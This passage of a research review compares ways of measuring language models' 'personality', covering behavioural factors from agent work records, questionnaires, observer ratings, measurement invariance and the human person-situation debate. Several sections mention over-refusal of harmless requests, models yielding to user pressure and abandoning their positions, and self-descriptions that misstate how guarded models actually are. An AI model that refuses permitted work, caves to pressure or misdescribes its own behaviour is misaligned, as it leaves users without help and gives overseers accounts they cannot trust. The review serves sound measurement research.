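The intervals assume that the 65 models are independent cases, which they aren't, because developers often build a new model from an earlier one or train several on similar data. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructed known family relationships between models from the text they generated. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual tests, gives each model family its own baseline in its statistical model, because treating related models as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow.

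Models from the same developer tend to have similar published scores. Differences between the 11 developers' averages account for about 51% of the variance in Planful scores, 39% for Responsible and 26% for Energetic. If developers made no difference, the expected share would be about 13%.

A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the similarity within groups. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), for example, 2,400 answers to 120 prompts counted as 407 independent ones. For a correlation between two scores, *ρ* is roughly the product of the two scores' similarities within groups. If each developer contributed six models and the similarity was 0.5 for both Planful and conscientiousness, the divisor would be 1 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.25, so 65 models would count as about 29. The interval for the correlation between Planful and conscientiousness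 would widen to between −0.26 and 0.47.

### Task success and release date

Zhao and colleagues also compared the factors with how often models succeeded and when developers released them.

| Factor | Correlation with task success | Correlation with release date |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Deliberate | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Talkative | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Responsible | −0.31 | −0.68 |
| Energetic | −0.20 | −0.53 |
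| Absolutist | −0.11 | −0.06 |

They conclude that planfulness "directly aids task success" and that the other changes are a drift in style, probably because developers now train agents to be terse as they work. The drift is better supported than the claim about planfulness. A correlation of −0.68 is large and would remain significant with far fewer independent cases. Training for agent work is a plausible cause, but newer models' records may also contain more reasoning, and reasoning in the first person singular would lower a Responsible score even if the messages to users were as polite as before.

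The claim about success needs a comparison of models from the same period. Newer models are more planful and presumably more capable for many other reasons. If release date correlated at 0.6 with success, for instance, the correlation between Planful and success among models of the same age would be:

(0.38 − 0.42 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.42²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.18

The same calculation would change the correlation for Responsible from −0.31 to 0.17. The 0.6 is only an assumption, but it shows how easily age could produce both results. An experiment would settle the question better, by running the same model with and without an instruction to state its plan at every step and comparing how many tasks each version completes.

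### Choosing the traits in advance

Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, also measured behaviour, but fixed four dimensions of "temperament" beforehand and built tests for each: Reactivity (how much answers change with the setting), Compliance (yielding to instructions or pressure), Sociality (unprompted attention to relationships) and Resilience (performance under stress). Jeong tested ten small open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

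A score based on what a model does has a clear meaning. To measure one part of Compliance, Jeong asked each model for an opinion, such as whether remote work is more productive than office work, then disagreed with it over five turns of rising pressure. Gemma 2 changed its position in every scenario and Qwen3 in none. Yet Qwen3 was the most easily misled by questions with false premises, such as one stating that Seoul is no longer South Korea's capital. A single score for "giving in" would have hidden the difference between yielding to pressure and accepting a false premise.

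The measurements are much weaker than the design. Jeong reports that the four dimensions are largely independent, because no correlation between them exceeded 0.42 in absolute value among the nine instruction-tuned models. But with so few models, a correlation of −0.41 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.84 to 0.35, so some of the dimensions could be closely related. Jeong also set the cut-offs between types using the same ten models that the types describe, and two of the measures rely partly on models' ratings of themselves.

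Simple keyword rules did most of the scoring, which can produce obvious errors. For example, one Sociality test compares replies to a plain request with replies to a request that adds "The team is exhausted and morale is low." The list of social words includes "team" and "morale", so a model can raise its score by repeating words from the request.

Still, Zhao and colleagues could not have found Jeong's Compliance dimension in their data. Factor analysis can only group the features it is given, and none of their 318 features records whether an agent abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They would have to decide in advance that this behavior matters and add a feature for it.

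## The case against applying human personality traits to models

Most of the scores described so far use trait names that psychologists developed for people. Some researchers think such scores are a mistake, however carefully they are collected. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare them to the reading from a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero wouldn't mean it had died.

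Human personality includes characteristic ways of thinking and feeling as well as behaving. Neuroticism, for example, includes a tendency to worry. A questionnaire records a model's answers about worrying, and a style score records its use of words that worried people tend to use. If models don't worry, neither method can measure how easily they do, and on this view a longer questionnaire or more writing samples wouldn't help. Even if models had something like feelings, they might not differ from one another along the five dimensions used to describe people.

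### Six requirements for a trait

*LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) lists six characteristics that psychologists commonly expect of personality traits. It compares each with published research on language models, mostly studies using Big Five questionnaires, and concludes that models do not fully meet any of them.

| A trait should | What Zierahn and colleagues found in the research on models |
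|---|---|
| Be internal to the individual | Some studies found coherent answers, but others found that answers depend on the test's format |
| Be stable over time | Too little evidence, with conflicting results |
| Be consistent across situations | Scores change with the prompt, the assigned persona and the conversation partner |
| Distinguish individuals | Most models have similar, socially desirable profiles |
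| Influence behaviour | Mixed results |
| Summarise behaviour well | Items such as "I leave my belongings around" don't apply to models |

Some of these verdicts are weaker than others. Missing or mixed evidence doesn't establish that models' traits are unstable or unrelated to their behaviour. Many of the studies behind the verdict on consistency told models to adopt a personality, and being able to play a role doesn't rule out having a personality of one's own. The finding that scores change when someone only rewords the prompt is more worrying. The last verdict is most convincing when applied to questionnaires, but researchers can rate a model's writing without asking it about things like its belongings.

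### Measurement invariance

Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that a model lacks a personality. Researchers can instead test whether a questionnaire works in the same way for models as for people, a property that psychologists call measurement invariance. A simple equation for the answer to one item is:

answer = *α* + *λξ* + error

Here *ξ* is the respondent's trait level, *λ* is how strongly the trait affects the answer, and *α* is the average answer when *ξ* is zero. The item is invariant if respondents with the same trait level have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to.

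Suppose that people's average answer to a set of agreeableness items is 3.5 + 0.8*ξ*, where *ξ* is their agreeableness in standard deviations from the human average. Suppose also that the average for models is 4.5 + 0.1*ξ*, because developers have trained all of them to sound considerate. A score of 4.3 would then indicate a person one standard deviation more agreeable than the average human, but a model two standard deviations less agreeable. If *λ*, the coefficient of *ξ*, were zero for models, their scores would contain no information about agreeableness.

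Psychologists distinguish several degrees of invariance. The weakest, configural invariance, requires only that the same items group together in both populations. Metric invariance also requires equal values of *λ*, and scalar invariance requires equal values of *α* as well. A researcher needs scalar invariance to say that a model is more agreeable than the average person.

Similar average questionnaire scores for models and people are not enough to show that human personality traits apply to models. A program that answers 4 to every item on a five-point scale scores 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reversed ones, so it averages 3 if the questionnaire has equal numbers of each. In one sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, people's averages on the Big Five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the program's scores would look roughly human even though its answers don't depend on the questions.

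### Tests of the human factor structure

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer the 60-item BFI-2 as 100 different characters, such as a vegan who works in marketing and practises yoga every day. When people take the BFI-2, factor analysis sorts the items into five clear groups, one for each trait. None of the models' answers produced those groups.

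The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which measures how well a grouping of items chosen beforehand explains the answers. The table shows the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is a common threshold for an acceptable fit. The models' figures are for items presented in separate prompts.

| Respondents | Reliability (alpha) | Fit, each trait alone | Fit, each trait with three facets | Fit, all five traits together |
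|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

GPT-4's answers were as reliable as people's, but the human trait structure usually fitted them much worse. The human data also fell short of 0.95 in every column, and the last human figure comes from a different questionnaire. Christopher Soto and Oliver John, who developed the BFI-2, had achieved an acceptable or nearly acceptable fit for people by allowing for a general tendency to agree. Sühr and colleagues tried the same analysis on the models' answers, but it found no solution for any model. One hundred characters is a small sample for 60 items, though, and all three models are old. Serapio-García and colleagues found stronger signs of a meaningful structure in larger and instruction-tuned models, although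 factor analysis wasn't one of their main tests.

Zierahn and colleagues published a much larger test in July 2026, in which the respondents were different models rather than different characters. They first reviewed the items in five Big Five questionnaires and found that the originals were not suitable enough for describing models, but that adapted items could be. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were also nearly indistinguishable from one another, with correlations of at least 0.92.

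The 3% figure doesn't rule out real differences between models. If the remaining variance were random error, the average of 100 answers would still have a reliability of 0.76. It is a bigger problem that the four trait scores rise and fall together, because averaging can't separate them. Someone who knew a model's score on one trait would learn very little from the other three. Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the results suggest that training shifts scores towards socially desirable traits, which could make several traits move together.

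Models may also differ in how readily they claim to have experiences. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from empathy to well-being. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the scores. Models at one end more readily endorsed statements about inner experience, and those at the other end more readily endorsed socially desirable ones. The models disagreed less about some items when asked to answer as a typical human, and a score based on those items correlated at 0.86 with the dimension.

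This is one way for invariance to fail. A person who denies feeling sad is probably fairly cheerful, but a model that denies it may have learned to deny having any feelings, and might also deny feeling joy. The explanation is incomplete, however. Human raters scored the items on six properties, including inner experience and social desirability, which together explained only 22% of the variation in how items related to the dimension.

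Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, object that tests of invariance are too strict because questionnaires often fail them between human populations. They cite a comparison of 12 East Asian and Northern European countries in which full invariance was hard to achieve, although partial adjustments still allowed meaningful comparisons. This is a good reason not to demand a perfect match between models and people, but it doesn't adequately defend a test on which four supposedly different traits are almost identical.

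Models come closer to the human structure when they imitate particular people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people's Big Five answers with those of models simulating them. In many conditions the items grouped as they do in people, sometimes after the researchers removed a single openness item. This matching of groups is the weakest form of invariance, but one model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, failed to show it in one condition. The successes are evidence that models can reproduce how human traits fit together, which is useful for simulating survey respondents, but they don't establish that the models have those traits when they aren't imitating anyone.

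### How far the objection reaches writing style

A style score avoids some of these problems. A model writing a holiday plan doesn't have to say whether it ever feels sad, so its willingness to claim feelings affects the score less. But if the researcher converts its style into a Big Five score, the conversion needs measurement invariance too.

In the earlier password example, the answer with more warm words scored higher on agreeableness because people who use such words tend to be more agreeable. If developers trained every assistant to thank users for their questions, warm words would be common in all models' text and might be unrelated to the rest of what agreeableness is supposed to include. A judge model has a similar problem if it learned what agreeable writing looks like from human text.

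The style measurements don't depend on converting them into personality traits. If 12% of a model's words are warm, that is true whether or not the model has a personality. The same goes for direct comparisons of how polite two models' replies are.

Dimensions derived from models' own behaviour, such as the Planful factor that Zhao and colleagues found in work records, don't need weights from people either. But they still have to mean the same thing for every model. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume this even with ordinary benchmarks, because developers train models on different data. Two models could both have low Planful scores, one because it rarely plans and the other because its plans are missing from the public record.

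Measuring behaviour instead of self-descriptions doesn't automatically solve the problem. Meyer and colleagues also gave models risk-taking measures that included behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. Some models might prefer whichever option has a certain label or position, and the only way to detect this is to vary where the risky option appears. Across 29 scales and tasks, the models' answers looked much less consistent on tests that balanced the direction of the items or options (*r* = −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). On one balanced behavioural task, alpha fell to −0.52.

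Free text has no option A or B, so this bias can't affect it, but other biases could. For example, a judge that favours long replies might give the wordiest model high scores for warmth, diligence and openness, and the three scores would seem to support one another.

Free text can produce a more human-like structure than questionnaires do. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes how Ye and colleagues inferred models' values from their writing. The results largely matched the pattern in Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, whereas questionnaires about values had given inconsistent results. A questionnaire may therefore fail because the method is flawed, not because models have nothing to measure. But values are not personality traits, and a scoring system that has learned the theory could produce the theory's pattern even if the text lacks it.

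### Questionnaires written for models

If human questionnaires don't suit models, researchers could write new ones. Contreras (2026) tested this approach in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using the 300-item questionnaire mentioned earlier.

Contreras began with 12 kinds of behaviour that previous research had found to vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests and agreeing with users too readily. For each, the questionnaire had 20 statements to rate and five scenarios with a choice of actions. Contreras worded the items as tendencies rather than feelings, using "I tend to" instead of "I feel". Factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors, based on 100 of the statements. The factors were highly reliable (alpha of at least 0.93) and reappeared when Contreras analysed a second set of answers from the same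 models. No correlation between these factors and the Big Five remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

To compare the models' answers with their behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary requests that let the models show these tendencies, and collected 2,500 replies. Three judge models rated every reply, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

| Factor | What a high scorer claims to do | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judges' ratings | Human and judges' ratings |
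|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt to the user, structure answers | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stay within the request, withhold judgment | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuse ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Be original and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Add disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Self-reports correlated with human ratings at an average of 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. They failed most clearly on guardedness, because people and judges agreed most closely about that trait. Claude Opus 4.6's self-report placed it 1.98 standard deviations below the average model in guardedness, but people rated it slightly above average. Even for verbosity, the factor on which self-reports did best, the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted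 how many words the models wrote (*r* = 0.12).

With only 25 models, the results for individual factors are imprecise, but their average is still strong evidence that using suitable vocabulary doesn't make models' self-descriptions accurate. The ratings weren't reliable enough to allow a perfect correlation, but correlations of about 0.55 to 0.78 were possible.

The format of the questions may be part of the problem. When Contreras compared the statements with the scenarios about the same behaviours, the models' rankings on one were unrelated to their rankings on the other (average *r* = −0.07). How a model describes itself when rating statements may not match how it acts when someone gives it a task.

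### Personality as reputation

People and judges in Contreras' study agreed moderately well about how models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. Another reply to the objection is to study these impressions without claiming anything about an inner trait. The psychologist Robert Hogan distinguishes a person's identity, which is how they see themselves, from their reputation, which is how others see them. On this view, a model's personality is its reputation among the people who read its text.

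*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* similarly interprets Big Five ratings of dialogue as "personality-like impressions" and doesn't conclude that the models have personalities in the psychological sense. This answers the objection that models lack inner traits but gives up much of what makes a trait useful.

Personality traits can lose their explanatory value when applied to models. Psychologists use a person's agreeableness to help explain why that person behaves considerately. If a model is "agreeable" only in the sense that readers find its text agreeable, its agreeableness can't explain why it writes that way. The explanation has to come from something else, such as its training or instructions.

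A reputation also depends on the setting. In the same study of dialogue, the perceived traits changed with the assigned role and expressive style even when the personality description in the prompt stayed the same. So a judge's ratings of a few customer-service replies may not apply when the model writes code. The score has to come with a description of the role, the task and the readers.

The biggest problem with applying trait words to models is that these words usually carry expectations about other behavior. Someone who calls a colleague considerate probably expects that colleague to help in a crisis. Readers may expect the same from a model that sounds considerate, although a rating of its tone doesn't justify this. A disclaimer may not prevent the confusion. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* uses "personality" only for patterns in questionnaire answers and rejects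 the human meaning, but most people will understand the words in its title in their human sense. Sühr and colleagues warn that a flawed test could seem to detect psychopathic tendencies in a model and lead developers to spend money on a problem that doesn't exist.

A narrower description, such as "readers found its replies to complaints warm", would avoid much of this problem because it doesn't imply that the model has a warm personality or would treat an angry customer fairly. A company could test the model's fairness by giving it complaints from angry customers and checking what it offers them.

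## Whether questionnaire scores and judgements of text agree

Published correlations between language models' questionnaire scores and the personality traits readers infer from their text range from below zero to about 0.9. The highest come from studies in which one model plays many characters, but studies that compare different models have mostly found much lower correlations.

### One model playing many characters

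Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o. Each chatbot's prompt used five adjectives, such as "energetic", to set one Big Five trait extremely high or extremely low. The prompt also told the chatbot to interview a job applicant, help with a stressful working day, offer social support, plan a trip or teach a topic. The chatbots answered three Big Five questionnaires. Then 500 people each talked with one chatbot and rated its personality on a 15-item questionnaire.

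Scores on the three questionnaires correlated closely with one another, at 0.85 to 0.88 on average. They matched the users' judgements much less closely, except on agreeableness. The two middle columns below show how far apart the "high" and "low" chatbots were on a five-point scale, averaged over the five tasks.

| Trait | Gap in questionnaire scores | Gap in users' ratings | Correlation between questionnaires and users |
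|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.56 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.68 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Extraversion | 3.65 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 3.37 | 2.42 | 0.58 |
| Neuroticism | 3.80 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

Chatbots told to be extraverted described themselves as 3.65 points more extraverted than those told to be introverted, but users saw a difference of only 0.73 points. The tasks may explain some of this gap, since an introverted job interviewer still has to ask questions and a careless teacher still has to explain the topic. The correlation between chatbots' self-reported extraversion and users' ratings of it was 0.40 when chatbots helped with a working day and 0.03 when they offered social support.

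Zou and colleagues describe the agreement as poor, but it is close to what psychologists find in people. They cite a meta-analysis in which people's self-reports correlated with others' ratings of them at an average of 0.36, and the five correlations in the table average 0.32. The comparison is uneven because the chatbots, unlike people, were given a list of adjectives to act out, while the users had only a few minutes with each chatbot. The correlations also seem to include all 500 chatbots, including, for each trait, the 400 that had no instructions about it.

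Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, found much stronger agreement by using language models as the observers. They created 100 characters on GPT-4o and set each one's level on all five traits. For each character, fifteen other GPT-4o agents played friends, relatives and colleagues. Each agent had five conversations with the character and then rated it on the 50-item IPIP questionnaire. Correlations between the observers' average ratings and the characters' own answers ranged from about 0.65 for openness to 0.90 for conscientiousness.

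Several differences from the study by Zou and colleagues could have raised these figures. The average of 15 observers' ratings contains less random error than one user's rating. The conversations were also about situations meant to reveal personality. The observers and the character were the same model, so they may have associated the same phrases with the same adjectives.

Huang and Hadfi also asked people to read some of the conversations and rate the characters.

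| Trait | Prompt and self-report | Prompt and observer models | Human readers and self-report | Human readers and observer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.97 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Neuroticism | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The self-reports match the prompt almost perfectly because the character's adjectives were still in the prompt when the model answered the questionnaire. With "timid" and "silent" in its prompt, a model can rate itself as introverted without any information about how it behaves.

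Huang and Hadfi conclude that observer models match human judgement better than self-reports do. The correlations are weak evidence for this because there were only 16 human ratings. The correlation of 0.63 between human ratings and self-reports of agreeableness has a 95% interval from about 0.20 to 0.86, which includes the observers' 0.85. The errors are more convincing evidence. The observers' scores were closer than the self-reports to the human ratings for every trait, and also when the researchers used Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 instead of GPT-4o. On agreeableness, GPT-4o's self-reports were off by an average of 1.19 points and its observers by 0.47.

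One character, Ethan, was set to the lowest possible agreeableness. Ethan scored 1.7 out of 5 on the questionnaire, but the observers' average rating was 3.0. When an older colleague asked for advice on allocating a project's time and people, Ethan suggested dividing them evenly and apologised for not being more help. Across all 100 characters, observers rated agreeableness 0.91 points higher than the characters did. Huang and Hadfi suspect that training models to please users has biased the models' self-reports. Ethan's case suggests that the training affected the conversation more, since Ethan followed the instruction to be disagreeable when answering the questionnaire but not when talking to the colleague.

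### Different models and different traits

The two methods agree much less when researchers compare models without assigned characters. Across the 25 models that Contreras tested, the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings of ordinary replies was only 0.09. Zhao and colleagues also found no clear match between questionnaire scores and agents' work records.

Agreement can depend on whether people or models rate the text. In Contreras' study, self-reported responsiveness matched judge models' ratings better (0.53) than people's (0.18), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Adjusting for the length, formatting and exclamation marks of the replies didn't remove the link between self-reports and judges. This is a single result among five factors, so it could be due to chance. But Huang and Hadfi's openness scores show the same pattern, with self-reports correlating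 at about 0.65 with observer models and −0.25 with people. A study that uses only judge models could therefore find agreement that human readers wouldn't confirm.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared traits within each model. They used a dataset of 104 real queries to chatbots and requests for advice, each with five ready-made replies. People had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as agreeable if agreeable people tended to identify with it. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each reply, averaged the results for each trait, and ranked the five traits. They compared this ranking with the one from the model's questionnaire scores.

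The rankings from the replies had an average correlation of 0.26 with those from the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 0.11 with those from a 10-item version. The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.77. These figures show whether a model that rates itself as more agreeable than open also favours agreeable replies over open ones, but not whether one model is more agreeable than another, because all eight models could have the same ranking.

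A ranking of five traits is also a very noisy measure. Correlations between random rankings of five things have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average for eight models would have a standard error of about 0.18. The average of 0.26 is therefore not clearly different from zero, and individual models ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. The evidence for a gap between the replies and the questionnaires is stronger (p = 0.016).

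Part of the gap comes from how the questionnaires are worded. Models could usually identify which trait a questionnaire item was meant to measure, but could rarely do so for the replies. Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The trait being measured explained 49% of the variance in a model's answers to the original Big Five items, but only 24% with the rewritten items. The rewritten items also produced questionnaire scores that agreed better with the replies.

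The replies are fixed, so the study measures which advice or opinion a model prefers more than how it writes when left to itself.

### Ratings of self-descriptions

Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff published a study in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026 that used both questionnaires and ratings of text. According to Mainz University, they questioned 70 people and seven models, each model ten times. Both the people and the models completed questionnaires in German and answered open-ended questions about their interests, their hopes for the future and how they behave under stress. Ten people and six chatbots then rated the personality of each text's author.

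Both methods showed differences between the models and the people in the same direction. On the questionnaires, the models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. Human raters also scored the models' texts higher than the people's on every trait, especially emotional stability.

However, the raters were reading self-descriptions. If a model rates "Get stressed out easily" as very inaccurate and then writes that it stays calm under pressure, it has made the same claim twice. A rater who believes the written claim will agree with the questionnaire, even if the model doesn't sound calm when a user gets angry at it. The study is good evidence that models describe themselves consistently in questionnaire ratings and in prose, but it provides little evidence about their everyday style.

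The agreement is also about the average difference between models and people, so it doesn't establish that the model with the highest questionnaire score for agreeableness also wrote the most agreeable text. Since the human raters could tell who had written a text 83% of the time, some of them may have given high scores for emotional stability because they thought the author was a machine.

### How the same scores can produce a high and a low correlation

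A correlation describes a particular group, so it can be high among characters and near zero among models. In this invented example, four models each answer an agreeableness questionnaire and write replies, which readers rate. Each model does this three times, with different instructions. Each cell shows the questionnaire score followed by the readers' rating, both out of 5.

| Model | Told to be rude | No character | Told to be kind |
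|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6, 2.4 | 4.6, 4.0 | 5.0, 4.6 |
| B | 1.4, 2.0 | 4.4, 3.6 | 4.9, 4.3 |
| C | 1.2, 2.0 | 4.2, 3.6 | 4.8, 4.3 |
| D | 1.0, 2.4 | 4.0, 4.0 | 4.7, 4.6 |

Within each model, questionnaire scores and readers' ratings correlate at about 0.99 across the three instructions. The correlation across all 12 cells is 0.96, but it is exactly zero in the middle column, where the models have no character to play. Models A and D have the highest and lowest questionnaire scores, but readers find them equally agreeable.

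The instructions change the questionnaire scores by more than 3 points, while the models in the middle column differ by at most 0.6, so any correlation that includes the rude and kind characters will mostly reflect the instructions. The questionnaire would mislead a buyer choosing between models A and D, even though it would have appeared almost perfectly accurate in a study of characters.

Real differences between models can be even smaller. The three GPT models compared earlier differed by only 0.03 points on agreeableness, while Zou and colleagues' instructions changed it by 3.37 points. The high correlation that Serapio-García and colleagues found between questionnaires and social media posts also came from models playing characters.

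Giving a model characters to play doesn't guarantee agreement, though. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as members of demographic groups, such as people over 80 or people with right-wing views, and measured how their values changed. On a 40-item questionnaire, the changes resembled real differences between groups in the European Social Survey, with an average cosine similarity of 0.60, where 1 means the two patterns are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. When the changes were measured from the probabilities of replies, the average was −0.03. A prompt that says "over 80" tells a model less directly how to write than one that says "extremely talkative", so the model has to work out what such a person would say. The models seem to have done this on the questionnaire but not in their choice of replies.

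### How random error lowers a correlation

Scores can also disagree because they contain random error. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, the expected correlation is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences rather than errors, so the same test can be reliable in one group and unreliable in another. Suppose that a questionnaire and a text rating measure the same trait, each with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the true scores of characters have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the reliability of each measure is 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.09) = 0.96. If the true scores of models without characters have a standard deviation of only 0.2, it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09) = 0.31. The two measures would correlate at 0.96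 among characters and 0.31 among models, even though they are equally precise in both groups.

Random error could explain some weak correlations between models, but it doesn't explain most of Contreras' results. On guardedness, the human ratings had a reliability of 0.62. The questionnaire scores hardly changed between runs, so their reliability in this sense was about 0.97. Perfect agreement would have produced a correlation of √(0.62 × 0.97) = 0.78, and the observed correlation was −0.14. Dividing the observed correlation by 0.78 corrects for random error and gives −0.18. This correction moves a correlation further from zero but never changes its sign, so it can't turn Contreras' result, or the −0.20 that Zhao and colleagues found for agreeableness, into evidence of agreement.

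Verbosity is the exception. The human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for this raises the correlation from 0.40 to about 0.71, so models may describe their wordiness fairly well. But the correction also widens the 95% interval, which originally ran from −0.18 to 0.70 and now runs from about −0.3 to more than 1. These 25 models are too few to tell.

The reliability of the users' ratings of Zou and colleagues' chatbots is unknown, because only one person rated each chatbot. But if the questionnaires have a reliability of 0.85, the formula implies that a correlation of 0.58 for agreeableness is only possible if the users' ratings have a reliability of at least 0.58² / 0.85 = 0.40, since the true correlation can't exceed 1. If users were equally reliable in judging extraversion, the corrected correlation for that trait would be 0.20 / √(0.85 × 0.40) = 0.34.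 To raise it to 0.90, their reliability would have to be about 0.06, meaning that 94% of the variance in their ratings was noise. Random error therefore probably explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. Having five or ten people rate each chatbot would give a better estimate of how much it explains.

Song and colleagues found that, in the models' probabilities, replies linked to the same trait were no more alike than replies grouped at random. If the averages for the five traits differ only by chance, their ranking has a reliability near zero and shouldn't correlate with anything. That could explain the whole gap between the replies and the questionnaires. Adding more replies might not help, because there may be no real differences between the traits to find.

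The replies do work as a measure for people. When Song and colleagues tested people whose data they had not used to label the replies, those people's questionnaire answers helped predict which replies they identified with. The likely problem is that the models' preferences among replies aren't organised by the Big Five, whatever their questionnaire answers suggest.

### What a disagreement proves

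If questionnaire scores and readers' judgements differ by more than random error can explain, one or both may be wrong about the trait, or they may be measuring different things. The correlation between them can't show which explanation is right, so researchers need a third source of evidence.

Contreras compared both measures with simple counts of words and phrases. If verbosity means how much a model writes, people's ratings measured it better than the questionnaire did. Models that wrote longer replies received higher verbosity ratings from people (*r* = 0.44), while the models' own verbosity scores were only weakly related to length (0.12). Disclaimers showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.26.

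The counts show the opposite pattern for guardedness. Models that used more refusal phrases described themselves as more guarded (0.39, though the interval includes zero), but readers rated them as less guarded (−0.42). Contreras took this as a sign that the list of refusal phrases was faulty and didn't interpret the result. The list may be faulty, since a phrase can look like a refusal without being one. But this assumes that the readers were correct, which the comparison was partly meant to test. Having people check whether each reply refused the request would give better evidence than the ratings or the phrase list.

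Readers can misjudge a model's personality. In Zou and colleagues' travel-planning task, users' ratings of a chatbot's agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated at 0.71 and 0.76 with their ratings of the whole experience. Each user gave all of these ratings after one conversation, so someone annoyed by a rude travel planner might also rate it as disorganised, even if the itinerary was perfect. The questionnaire could then also be wrong, because the model's answers repeat the prompt.

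For characters, the two methods most likely disagree because they measure different things. Huang and Hadfi's study comes close to an experiment on this, because the same model produced both scores. GPT-4o gave Ethan 1.7 for agreeableness when it answered as Ethan with the adjectives in its prompt. When it answered as his friends, relatives and colleagues, with the conversations in its prompt instead, the average was 3.0. Both scores may be reasonable given the information GPT-4o had, but only the second was based on anything Ethan had said.

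## Whether a model's style is stable across situations

Each of Ethan's observers had five conversations with him. If GPT-4o would have written differently as Ethan in other conversations, their ratings describe those conversations better than they describe Ethan. Any score based on writing style has this problem, because a trait has to recur across situations. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether even people are consistent enough to have traits.

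### The dispute about people

Walter Mischel started the argument over whether people behave consistently across situations with his 1968 book, *Personality and Assessment*. Researchers had assumed that a person who is more conscientious or sociable than others in one situation will also be so in most others, but their own data did not support this. In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004), Mischel recalls a 1929 study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. Daily records covered behaviour such as how much each boy talked at meals, and the average correlation between situations was about 0.14. The other studies Mischel reviewed found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4.

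Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are noisy and that averaging over many occasions restores consistency. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, tested this on 42 students, who recorded their feelings when an alarm went off twice a day for six weeks. They estimated that happiness at one random moment of work would correlate at 0.11 with happiness at one of recreation. When they averaged about 28 moments of each, the correlation was 0.77.

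Averaging raised the correlations between situations much less for other feelings. Even after averaging, how productive students felt at work correlated at only 0.19 with how productive they felt during recreation. But how productive they felt at work in the first three weeks correlated at 0.75 with how productive they felt at work in the next three. The students were consistent within each situation, but those who felt most productive at work were usually not the ones who felt most productive during recreation.

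Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, argues that both sides of that debate were right. Several times a day, participants in his research rated how extraverted, agreeable and so on they were acting. A typical person varied more from moment to moment than people's averages differed from one another, but people's averages from two different weeks correlated at about 0.9. Fleeson therefore treats a trait as a distribution of momentary behaviour, with a stable centre and a wide spread. The more recent *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* attributes 48–58% of the variation in momentary Big Five behaviour to differences between people. The 0.9 correlation doesn't mean that people act the same way at work as at parties, because two ordinary weeks contain much the same mix of work, meals and parties.

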